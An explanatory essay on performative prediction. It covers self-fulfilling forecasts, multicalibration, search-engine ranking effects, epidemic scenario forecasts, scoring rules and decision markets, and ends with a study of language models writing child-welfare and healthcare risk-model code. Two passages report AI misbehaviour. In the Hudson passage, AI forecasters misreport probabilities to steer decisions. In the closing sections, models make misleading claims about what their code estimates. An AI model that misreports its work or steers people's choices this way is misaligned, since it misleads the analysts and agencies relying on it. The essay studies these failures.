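Economists were arguing about such feedback long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory could never produce reliable economic forecasts. He said that a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong, a problem that forecasts of natural events did not have. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), with the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing.

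In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied to the pessimists. Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. All three accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether a forecaster could allow for the change and still be right.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if a pollster published a forecast of 50%, and each point added to the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by a fifth of a point, because some voters side with the underdog. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 58%. But a forecast of 58.3% will come true, because it lowers the candidate's vote from 60% by about 1.7 points.

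In general, some forecast will come true after publication as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecast is p, with both between 0 and 1. The gap R(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and zero or less at p = 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero at some p, and that forecast comes true. For the lender, it is 20%.

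This counters Morgenstern's claim that accurate public forecasts are impossible in principle, but only proves that such a forecast exists. A forecaster still has to find it without knowing R. The argument also fails if people react to a cut-off, as in the school example, because the outcome jumps there.

### Accurate forecasts that are not worth having

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even if a small change in a prediction makes outcomes jump. This holds when predictions change outcomes but not features, and outcomes stay within fixed limits.

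His standard of accuracy is *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to match outcomes on average within each of many groups as well as overall. For every test c on a list chosen in advance, the average of c(X, p) × (Y − p) must be close to zero. A test might equal 1 for borrowers under 30 with a predicted risk above 15%, and 0 for everyone else. The predictions pass this test if the number of defaults in that group is close to the number predicted.

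One algorithm that achieves this works through people one at a time:

1. For each prediction it could make about the next person, it adds up its past errors (actual outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to errors on similar people with similar predictions.
2. A positive total means that past predictions of this kind were too low, and a negative total means they were too high. The algorithm looks for a prediction where the total is zero.
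3. If the total is zero or more for a prediction of 1, it predicts 1. Otherwise, if the total is zero or less for a prediction of 0, it predicts 0.
4. After many people, the final forecaster picks one of the rules used along the way at random and applies it to each new person.

The algorithm doesn't require a model of how people react. Its remaining error shrinks roughly as in ordinary machine learning, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, so 100 times as many people reduce it about tenfold. But the algorithm has to receive each person's outcome before it makes the next prediction. A lender that makes three-year loans could not meet that condition, though a navigation app could come close.

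Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated forecasts are stable under squared error, for yes-or-no outcomes and a suitable list of tests. They therefore share the weakness of the lender's 20%, and he gives a worst-case example. The actual rate is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average, and will pass any test that can't distinguish two almost identical forecasts. Yet the squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

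Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both have a squared error of only 0.01, since the event would happen 1% of the time after the first and 99% of the time after the second. If the event is default, almost everyone would repay in the first case and almost nobody would in the second, so the lender needs a criterion other than squared error to choose between them.

### Estimating the effect of a prediction

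To predict a new model's effects, the lender has to know how strongly its predictions affect defaults (0.5 in the invented example). Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose saving each prediction alongside the borrower's features and outcome, then fitting a second model that estimates the outcome from both the features and the prediction. This in effect treats the prediction as the action, and the target is E[Y(p) | X], the default rate among people with features X if the lender gave them all prediction p.

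The lender's records may not contain the answer. Suppose x measures an applicant's debts on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts a default rate of 0.30x, and the actual rate is also 0.30x. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

- Predictions have no effect, and the default rate is 0.30x whatever the lender does.
- Predictions matter, and the default rate is 0.15x + 0.5p. Since p is 0.30x, this also comes to 0.30x.

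If the lender switches to a model that predicts 0.10x, the two explanations imply different default rates. Among the most indebted applicants (x = 1), 30% will default if the first explanation is right and 20% if the second is. More records from the old model would not show which is right, because it gave everyone with the same debts the same prediction.

This is a failure of overlap. Conditional ignorability, which is harder to defend in the hospital cases, is not the problem here because a model that uses only recorded features can't be influenced by anything missing from the file, whereas a doctor can respond to unrecorded details at the bedside.

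Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three situations in which the lender's records are enough to detect the effect. The most reliable is when the predictions contain some randomness, for example because an institution adds noise to them to protect privacy. Similar applicants then receive different predictions, and the lender can compare their outcomes. But deliberately randomising predictions would mean charging people different interest rates by chance, which the researchers say lending regulation currently rules out.

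The effect can also be detected if the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would. Suppose the model's formula includes a term 0.2x², while the direct effect of debt on default is linear. If the default rate turns out to contain a term 0.1x², that term must come from the predictions, and each point of predicted risk must add half a point to the true risk. This inference depends entirely on the direct effect being linear. The default rate might curve with debt for reasons unrelated to the lender, and the lender could not use its records to distinguish that curve from one caused by the predictions.

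A lender that offers only a few interest rates can compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off, as researchers did with Wisconsin's risk labels. This comparison gives the effect near the cut-off. Extending it to everyone else requires assuming that a given prediction adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

The researchers tested their approach on American census data about income, with an invented effect of predictions added. In all three situations, the second model correctly anticipated outcomes under a new predictive model. When none of the three applied, including the old predictions made the second model less accurate than leaving them out. Because the researchers built the effect into the data, the test supports their mathematics but can't show how often real records meet the conditions. They advise institutions to change their models in small steps, because estimates become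 less trustworthy as a new model's predictions get further from the old ones.

### How much one forecaster can change

Morgenstern had noticed that a single dominant forecast would affect events more than one of several competing forecasts. A recent measure called *performative power* puts a number on this. It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

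performative power = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions, of the average distance between people's current outcomes and their outcomes under that action

The invented lender can cut its borrowers' default rate from 20% to 10% by predicting zero, so its power over them is at least 0.10. If it serves a fifth of the borrowers in a city, its power over all the city's borrowers is at least 0.02.

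Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple economic model in which a monopoly has the most performative power and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because customers of one can switch to the other. A borrower who gets a bad offer from one lender can likewise try another, but that would be little protection if all the lenders relied on the same credit score.

Search engines provide the best measurement so far. They predict which results people want and show those first, and people may click on them partly because they come first. Whether position affects clicks in this way was a central question in a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service and pushing rival services down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

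For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on the user's screen. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 queries. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Moving it down and also adding advertisements or shopping boxes cut them by 66%. The effect of position was larger on Bing, but that estimate is less precise because participants rarely used Bing.

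If people had clicked purely according to fixed preferences, rearranging the page would have made no difference. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search, so the comparison doesn't rely on assumptions about unrecorded confounders. But it covers a small group of volunteers and measures only the immediate effect of position on clicks. It doesn't test the loop described by the theory of retraining, in which a search engine trains its next model on those clicks.

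The researchers also roughly estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google and that 70% of those come while it ranks in the top two results. They take the effect of moving it down to be four-fifths of the measured 66%, to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30%. This result is better read as an illustration than as a conservative lower bound, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it, because the 70% is an assumption and the 80% is close to the highest share reported in the Commission's decision (82%).

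### Evidence from outside the theory

There is some evidence of similar effects elsewhere. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research suggesting that house price estimates from Zillow, an American property website, affect sale prices. They also cite studies in which high expectations improved people's performance at school, in sport and at work, though those expectations came mostly from teachers, coaches and managers rather than from predictive models. There are cases in medicine too, such as prognoses after cardiac arrest that lead doctors to withdraw life support.

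The evidence is weaker for lending, the theory's original example. Perdomo and colleagues cite a paper by Gustavo Manso, which is a theoretical model of how credit ratings affect companies' debt. They introduce their bank as "a simplified example", and their own experiments start from a real dataset but simulate how people respond to the model. It is reasonable to think that more expensive loans are harder to repay, but the 0.5 in the invented example could be 0.05 for real borrowers. The stable forecast would then be about 10.5%, and the lender could safely ignore the problem.

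Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to a range of models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be slow, expensive and in some cases unethical. Most experiments in the field therefore add an invented reaction to a fixed dataset. These experiments can show whether an algorithm works when people react as assumed, but not whether people actually react that way.

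They mention two papers that use real data, both on cases where only the outcome changes, and neither paper's data was made public. Wisconsin's dropout scores were a natural test of this kind, but the comparison of students near the high-risk cutoff was too small to tell whether the warnings had any effect.

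## Epidemic forecasts and forecasts conditional on a policy

If epidemiologists forecast a large wave of COVID-19 and the government responds with social distancing, the wave may never come. The forecast will then look wrong, even though it prompted the distancing that prevented the infections. The lender in the previous case could settle on a forecast that came true, but there may be no such forecast if a government acts only when the forecast exceeds some threshold.

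In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simple example in which no single forecast can be accurate. Policy-makers impose distancing if the forecast chance of an epidemic wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. If the forecast is above 50%, say 80%, they impose distancing and the true chance is zero. If it is lower, say 30%, they do nothing and the true chance is 100%.

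Perdomo analyses forecasts that switch randomly between 50% and just above 50%. Such forecasts would be right on average here too, but with them a wave would come about half the time, and distancing could have prevented every one.

### A separate forecast for each action

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate figure for each action open to policy-makers. In the example, the chance of a wave is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Policy-makers can compare the two figures and choose distancing without making either figure wrong. Because E[Y] depends on what the government decides, the forecaster has replaced it with E[Y(0)] and E[Y(1)], which do not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

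Boeken and colleagues consider an analyst who knows only which factors affect which others, not how strongly. They show that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action, and no unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome.

The first requirement fails if people read the forecast and stay at home without being ordered to. A forecast of "100% without distancing" could then turn out wrong because it frightened enough people into staying at home. Forecasters can fix this by including the public's behaviour in the forecast's conditions, for example by assuming that there is no order and that people mix as much as they did last month.

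The second requirement fails if officials know something that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose they impose distancing if the forecast is alarming or if they have private reports of a dangerous variant. After a calm forecast, they impose it only when the variant is present, so the outbreaks with distancing are severe. After an alarming forecast, they always impose it, so some of the outbreaks with distancing are severe and some are mild. The right figure for "with distancing" therefore still depends on the forecast.

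Some COVID-19 forecasters avoided the problem by looking only a few weeks ahead, which left a new policy little time to change the outcome. Such forecasts help a hospital schedule next week's staff but don't help a government plan a vaccination campaign.

### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest test of conditional forecasts in an epidemic began in December 2020, when American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes the first 16 rounds, 14 of which the Hub published. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

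Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two settings of one factor with two settings of another. A round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Other rounds fixed how well people complied with distancing and similar measures, how fast immunity faded, or whether regulators authorised a vaccine for children. Vaccination was a factor in 11 of the 16 rounds, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report. The Hub combined the teams' projections for each scenario into one, trimming the extremes.

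Reality never matched a scenario exactly, so a bad projection could mean that the model was poor or merely that its assumptions had not come true. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two in stages:

1. They checked whether the truth fell between the two settings of each factor, such as vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check.
2. They discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
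3. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenario closest to what had happened. In half of the rounds they could not choose between two scenarios, so they counted both equally.

Unexpected variants disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made another round obsolete before the Hub could release it.

The table gives the main results for the scenarios and weeks kept by this selection, except for the coverage figures, which are averages over all locations and rounds. The error score penalises a projection for missing the true value and for giving too wide a range. A ratio below 1 means the Hub did better than the alternative.

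| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes inside the Hub's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same share for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining models clearly improved the Hub's projections, though they were still overconfident. They performed worse than the four-week forecasts, but those forecasts usually drew on much more recent data. The projections were weakest at predicting increases. They correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose, which is when a government most needs warning.

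If the models were sound and the researchers had picked the most realistic scenarios, those scenarios should have had the lowest errors, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection based on less realistic assumptions was more accurate.

Howerton and colleagues also found no data good enough to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures. They did not test the difference between scenarios with and without a policy, which matters most for a decision. The Hub's projections informed the decision to recommend new booster vaccines for a wide range of ages from September 2022. After that, nobody could observe the same autumn without the recommendation. An evaluator could rerun the models with the true vaccine uptake, as the researchers suggest, but could still compare the results only with what happened under the recommendation.

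### Why a forecaster might talk down the better option

Suppose a health agency can choose between programme A, which would stop an outbreak 60% of the time, and programme B, which would stop it 5% of the time. It asks a forecaster for both probabilities, picks the programme with the higher one, and pays the forecaster according to squared error. Normally, this encourages honesty, because reporting the true probability p gives the lowest expected squared error. That minimum is p(1 − p), or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for B.

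| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Agency chooses | Forecaster's expected loss | Chance of stopping the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 5% (honest) | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 4% (false) | 5% (honest) | B | 0.0475 | 5% |

Lying about programme A cuts the forecaster's expected loss by about four-fifths, because programme B almost always fails and is therefore easy to predict. Later checks would not reveal the lie, because B would succeed 5% of the time, as forecast, and nobody would test the figure for A.

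Changing the scoring formula would not help, because no formula that treats all outcomes alike can ensure the best choice if the decision maker always picks the option with the most favourable forecast from a single forecaster. Othman and Sandholm proved this in 2010, and Hudson (2024) builds on their proof in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A human expert's conscience or reputation may outweigh the payment. Hudson is more worried about AI systems trained to predict accurately, which could learn to steer decisions if, for example, they search for whichever answer has the best expected score.

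### Random choices and adjusted scores

The agency can remove the incentive to lie by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose it runs the programme with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the forecaster's loss by the probability of the programme it ran. The forecaster's expected loss is then

0.9 × (loss on A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (loss on B / 0.1) = loss on A + loss on B

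The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which programme the agency favours. Honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875, and claiming 4% for A raises the expected loss to about 0.60. This is inverse probability weighting again, so every action must have some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that this condition is necessary for the forecaster to have a positive reason to be honest about every action.

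The agency must sometimes run the worse programme, which lowers its chance of stopping the outbreak from 60% to 54.5%. It could run the worse programme only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the loss by 100 on those occasions, making the payments very erratic. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, however small its probability. A government that promised to let one preventable epidemic in a hundred run its course would probably break the promise. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for a way to reward forecasts through a proxy instead.

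Boeken and colleagues offer another solution for decisions that come up repeatedly. If the agency runs the chosen programme in several similar outbreaks, it can estimate the unavoidable part of the squared error, p(1 − p), and subtract it. An honest forecaster then expects a loss of zero from either programme, so it no longer has a reason to favour B for being more predictable. However, this method needs at least two outcomes for each action the agency takes, so it doesn't work for a one-off decision about a pandemic. It also gives the forecaster no reason to forecast A carefully if the agency never runs it.

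### Paying for results

The agency could instead pay the forecaster a share of the benefit, for example $1 if the outbreak stops. The forecaster expects 60 cents if the agency runs A and 5 cents if it runs B, so it recommends A. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the agency can also learn how good A is by offering such shares at a range of prices, because the forecaster will buy them at any price up to 60 cents.

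That price reveals the full forecast when there are only two possible outcomes, but only the average value when there are more. Suppose one policy is certain to cause 100 deaths and another has a 1% chance of causing 10,000. If the agency cares only about the expected number of deaths, the two policies have the same value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the agency then can't reward the forecaster for revealing which kind of risk it faces without weakening the incentive to recommend the best policy.

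Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an assumption. If the agency knows that the programmes' success rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, it can add a bonus of up to 10 cents for accuracy. The forecaster would not recommend B to earn that bonus, because doing so would mean giving up an expected 55 cents.

Paying for results also requires the agency to put a value on every outcome in advance, including deaths, closed schools and lost income. Scoring forecasts for accuracy avoids that, because the agency can read the forecasts before deciding which outcome it prefers. Hudson also warns that some outcomes might change what the decision maker values or impair its ability to report the result honestly.

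### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to hire two forecasters and pay each the other's squared error minus its own. If both give the same forecasts, neither gains from an easy prediction, because it lowers both errors equally. The agency takes the higher forecast for each programme and chooses the programme with the highest figure.

If one forecaster falsely claims 4% for A and its rival says 60%, the agency still chooses A, and the first forecaster can expect to lose 0.56² = 0.31 to its rival. If both claim 4%, the agency chooses B and they score zero, but either could switch to 60% and expect to gain 0.31. If one forecaster exaggerates B's chance to 90%, the agency chooses B, and a rival who said 5% can expect to gain 0.85² = 0.72.

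Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can gain by changing its answers, the agency chooses the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Among formulas that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only those that create this kind of competition guarantee this result. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong unless the agency is willing to choose some of those actions at random.

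The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one expert knows more than the others. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and a market of experts gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert says that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert profits from correcting the figure for solar. Hudson's payments also reward doing better than someone else, so private knowledge could create the same temptation there.

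Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained alone learned to steer the simulated user's choice. They became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate across all the actions, and the user's benefit stopped growing. When networks trained in competition, their overall accuracy and the user's benefit kept improving, even when the competitors gave slightly different predictions. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. These results are encouraging, but Hudson built the incentive to steer into the training, and real forecasters may disagree for better reasons than the small random differences in this test.

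### Conditional markets and the reasons behind a decision

Even honest forecasters can mislead a decision maker if they predict what happens *when officials choose A* rather than what *choosing A would cause*. The two can differ because officials may choose A for a reason that also affects the outcome. Conditional prediction markets are particularly prone to this confusion. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price is roughly the event's probability. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless a stated condition is met.

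Suppose traders bet on the number of deaths in an epidemic, with one market for distancing and another for no distancing. Two variants are equally likely. Distancing halves deaths in either case:

| | Severe variant | Mild variant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without distancing | 40,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Deaths with distancing | 20,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 |

The government will identify the variant before it decides, and will impose distancing only if the variant is severe. Well-informed traders therefore expect 20,000 deaths in the first market and 10,000 in the second. Both prices are correct, but the variant confounds the comparison, so anyone who read them as effects would wrongly conclude that distancing doubles deaths.

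Ordinary markets require a similar assumption. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a scandal that raised a Maine Democratic candidate's chance of dropping out by 87 percentage points in a day, while the party's chance of winning rose by 9 points. Dividing 9 by 0.87 suggests that replacing him would raise the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. The post includes the caveat that this works only if the news didn't change the party's prospects in some other way.

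The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for using conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that such markets measure correlation. For example, if Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, traders might infer that she hated him and would harm the company in other ways. The share price conditional on his dismissal could then be low even if a new chief executive would do better.

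Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, replies that the two quantities differ only if the decision rests on information missing from the prices. He would therefore let insiders trade, announce the time of the decision in advance, or have the market make the decision. Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that even letting the market decide can fail. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it is the heads coin. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Traders should pay more for B, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

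A user of the betting site Manifold ran this market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed B up to about 90%. Anyone who relied on that early price would have picked the worse coin. The closing prices were right, however, and following them would produce heads 83.6% of the time (59% from B, plus 60% of the remaining 41% from A). In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early price was biased and attributes this to new information arriving after traders set the price but before the organisers decided. When the timing of a decision is uncertain, he suggests running a new market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as an option.

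In the remaining cases, officials will always know more than traders, and Hanson's most reliable answer is again to randomise. A government could roll two dice before each decision and, if both showed one, toss a coin to choose the policy. Prices conditional on that roll would show the policy's effect, because nothing else could have influenced the choice. But traders would get their money back 35 times out of 36, so they would have little reason to do research. Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise adopt. The contracts would then have to pay only when the rejection was random, since most other rejected proposals would have been rejected on their merits.

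## Language models asked to build a risk model

A risk model gives a separate prediction for each action only if its builder designs it to. Analysts increasingly leave this work to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In August and September 2026, Zhang and Coston tested whether these models pick the right quantity to predict. They described a dataset and a decision to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for prediction code. The decision required E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. Unless the request included some guidance, most of the code estimated E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past practice.

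### Screening calls about children

American child welfare agencies receive more than four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means opening an investigation. The aim is to find the children who would be in most danger if the agency did nothing.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues studied calls to the Allegheny County hotline mentioned earlier in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). They predicted re-referral (another call within six months). Earlier work had predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home. Removal can only happen after an investigation, so the records could not show the risk of removal for a child whose case the agency screened out.

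Investigations can lead to services that make another call less likely. A model trained on all the records therefore underestimates the risk of children those services helped, as the invented hospital's model did with group H.

Coston and colleagues trained one model on all the calls and another only on screened-out calls. The first looked better when tested against recorded outcomes, and the two looked about equal when tested on screened-out calls alone. The second model did better on a doubly robust test, which estimates how every case would have turned out without an investigation. That test also showed that the first model underestimated risk.

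They then looked at the children whom the agency had removed from home after an investigation. The agency screened in about half of all calls. If it had used the first model to choose that half, it would have screened out nearly 50% of these children, about as many as by choosing at random. The second model would have screened out 27%. The first model predicted removal with an AUC of 0.48, and the second with an AUC of 0.62. This check assumes that social workers removed the right children, and 0.62 is a modest score, but a screening tool that does no better than chance on the most serious cases is hard to defend.

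A check for racial bias can also be wrong if it relies on recorded outcomes. Judged against those outcomes, the second model looked badly calibrated by race because the agency had investigated Black families more often, which reduced their recorded risk. Under the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both Black and White children. In simulated data, Coston and colleagues applied a standard fairness correction to a model that had treated two groups equally well. The correction evened out the error rates on recorded outcomes, but the model then underestimated the risk of high-risk people in both groups, more so in the group that had received less help.

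### The request and its seven versions

Each request in Zhang and Coston's test contained a description of a dataset's columns, ten sample rows and an instruction to write Python code. In the child-welfare version, the code was to predict re-referral and "inform future screening decisions". According to the description, screened-in families had been referred to services such as counselling and home visits.

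The other two settings were healthcare and employment. The healthcare code had to predict patients' costs to help decide whom to enrol in a programme for people with complex needs. The employment code had to predict earnings to help find the people who would earn least without job training. In both settings, as in child welfare, the right target was the outcome without the intervention.

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each request:

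1. No guidance beyond the basic description.
2. A plain description of how decisions can affect outcomes and when staff will use the predictions.
3. The same, with a brief mention that "high risk" means high risk without the intervention.
4. The same, with that definition spelled out.
5. The target in mathematical notation, with an instruction to assume conditional ignorability.
6. An instruction to train only on people who did not receive the intervention, with the reason.
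7. Versions 5 and 6 together.

They sent every version 30 times to every model. With two sets of child-welfare data, that came to 9,240 responses. (The child-welfare results below are for the simpler set.)

They accepted three main ways of estimating the outcome without intervention. The code could train a model only on untreated people. It could train on everyone with the past decision as a feature, then set that feature to "no intervention" when predicting. Or it could use inverse probability weighting, giving treated people no weight. They rejected code that weighted the treated and untreated groups to resemble each other and then fitted one model to both, because that model's predictions still mix outcomes with and without treatment.

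Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and an author scored samples by hand to check it. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the scores. But its scores for whether the code used an accepted procedure differed from the author's in only one of about 420 responses.

### How often the code was right

The table shows the share of responses with an accepted procedure. The six earlier models include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the five newer ones include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

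| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, earlier models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance, newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description, earlier models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description, newer models | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full instructions, earlier models | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full instructions, newer models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Of the 34 correct child-welfare responses from newer models without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 7, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote none. In job training, one earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote 29 of the 36 correct responses from its set. The 51% for earlier models given a plain description of the child-welfare problem combines 89 correct responses out of 90 from GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with 2 out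 of 90 from the other three models.

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the job training data because those data are famous. They come from an American experiment, the National Supported Work demonstration, which researchers who study cause and effect have analysed for decades, so the models' training data probably included similar analyses. Zhang and Coston had renamed columns and altered values to make the source harder to recognise.

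Recognising a source does not ensure a good answer, though. The newer models named a related dataset, paper or author in 26% of healthcare responses and under 2% of job-training ones, yet they did far worse on healthcare. The study behind the healthcare data is known for showing that an algorithm using cost as a stand-in for medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A model that recognised the study might address the problem with using cost but fail to account for the programme's effect.

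A mistake in healthcare would also do less damage. Only about 0.9% of the patients had enrolled in the programme, so including them would usually change the predictions very little, whereas the agency in the child-welfare data had screened in about half the cases. Using cost to measure need is probably the bigger problem in healthcare. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health, so even a correct estimate of cost without the programme could be a poor guide to who needs it.

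### Mentioning the problem without fixing it

Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes and why that was a problem for training, but included code that didn't correct for it. The figure was 40% in healthcare and 14% in job training. The scores for explanations are less reliable than those for code. In the main check on newer models, Opus 4.8 and the author agreed on 95 of 105 explanations.

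Among the responses that mentioned the problem without fixing it, 63 of 86 in child welfare, 25 of 60 in healthcare and all 21 in job training contained an explicit warning. One job-training response, for example, used everyone's earnings to train the model and added that the model "does not estimate earnings without training".

These warnings suggest that the newer models often had the relevant knowledge but took the request literally. The child-welfare request was for "a predictive model for re_referred", the column of recorded outcomes, so code that predicts that column fulfills the request as worded. Only the purpose, to inform screening decisions, implies that the model should predict the risk without an investigation.

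The differences between models support this reading, since both could evidently describe the problem but differed in how often they corrected for it by default. Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses and corrected for it in none. Claude Opus 5.5 explained it in all 30 and corrected for it in 24. With the plain description added, both wrote correct code every time.

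Besides disclosing the effect of past decisions, that description said that the language models could use the screening decision in training, but that the finished risk model must not take it as an input, since workers would see the score before deciding. This is a strong hint about method, so the test can't show whether newer models would have done as well if Zhang and Coston had mentioned only that investigations may protect children.

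Some earlier models seem to have lacked the knowledge, or at least the ability to apply it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could follow the method when the child-welfare request specified which records to use, and wrote correct code in all 30 responses. When the request instead defined "high risk" in words, as a high risk of re-referral if screened out, the model seldom worked out the method and wrote correct code in 2 of 30 responses. When the request gave the target in mathematical notation, 18 of 30 were correct.

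Taking the request literally can still do harm. The request included the purpose of the predictions, and its list of columns showed that screened-in families were referred to services, so a careful statistician would have had enough information to correct the target or ask about it. A warning helps only if the analyst reads it and acts on it, and the call worker who eventually sees a low score may never see the warning. Among the child-welfare responses that mentioned the problem, more than a quarter did not plainly state that the code left it unsolved. Among the healthcare responses that did, more than half failed to state this plainly.

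### Misleading claims

Some responses wrongly described their code as estimating the outcome without intervention. In one, the code trained on both screened-in and screened-out children, but the explanation described the result as a ranking by risk "if a case were not screened in". Zhang and Coston call a claim misleading if the response claims to estimate the intended target but either its code does not do so or its explanation misdescribes the code.

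Among the earlier models, guidance made misleading claims more common, from 3.8% of responses without guidance to 8.1% of responses to the three plain-language versions. This is probably because a weaker model can repeat a request's description of the target even if it can't produce the matching code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano wrote 129 of the 131 misleading responses to those versions. Among the newer models, the rates were 1.1% without guidance and 0.15% with it. The true rates may be slightly higher, because in the main check on newer models, Opus 4.8 rated all 105 explanations as accurate, but the author found mistakes in three.

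An analyst might ask the model whether its code is sound. For child welfare, Zhang and Coston asked the six earlier models how confident they were, as a percentage, that their choice of training records avoided distortion by the services some children had received. The models could answer "N/A" if their approach did not attempt to avoid it. They did so for 306 of 410 responses with the wrong procedure and 104 of 830 with an accepted one. The question would therefore have exposed about three-quarters of the faulty code, but also raised some false alarms. An analyst would have to know about the problem to ask such a specific question, however, and the result also depended on how the answer options were worded. In 331 cases, a model that had answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage chose a level of confidence when offered categories such as "somewhat confident".

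### Assumptions left unstated

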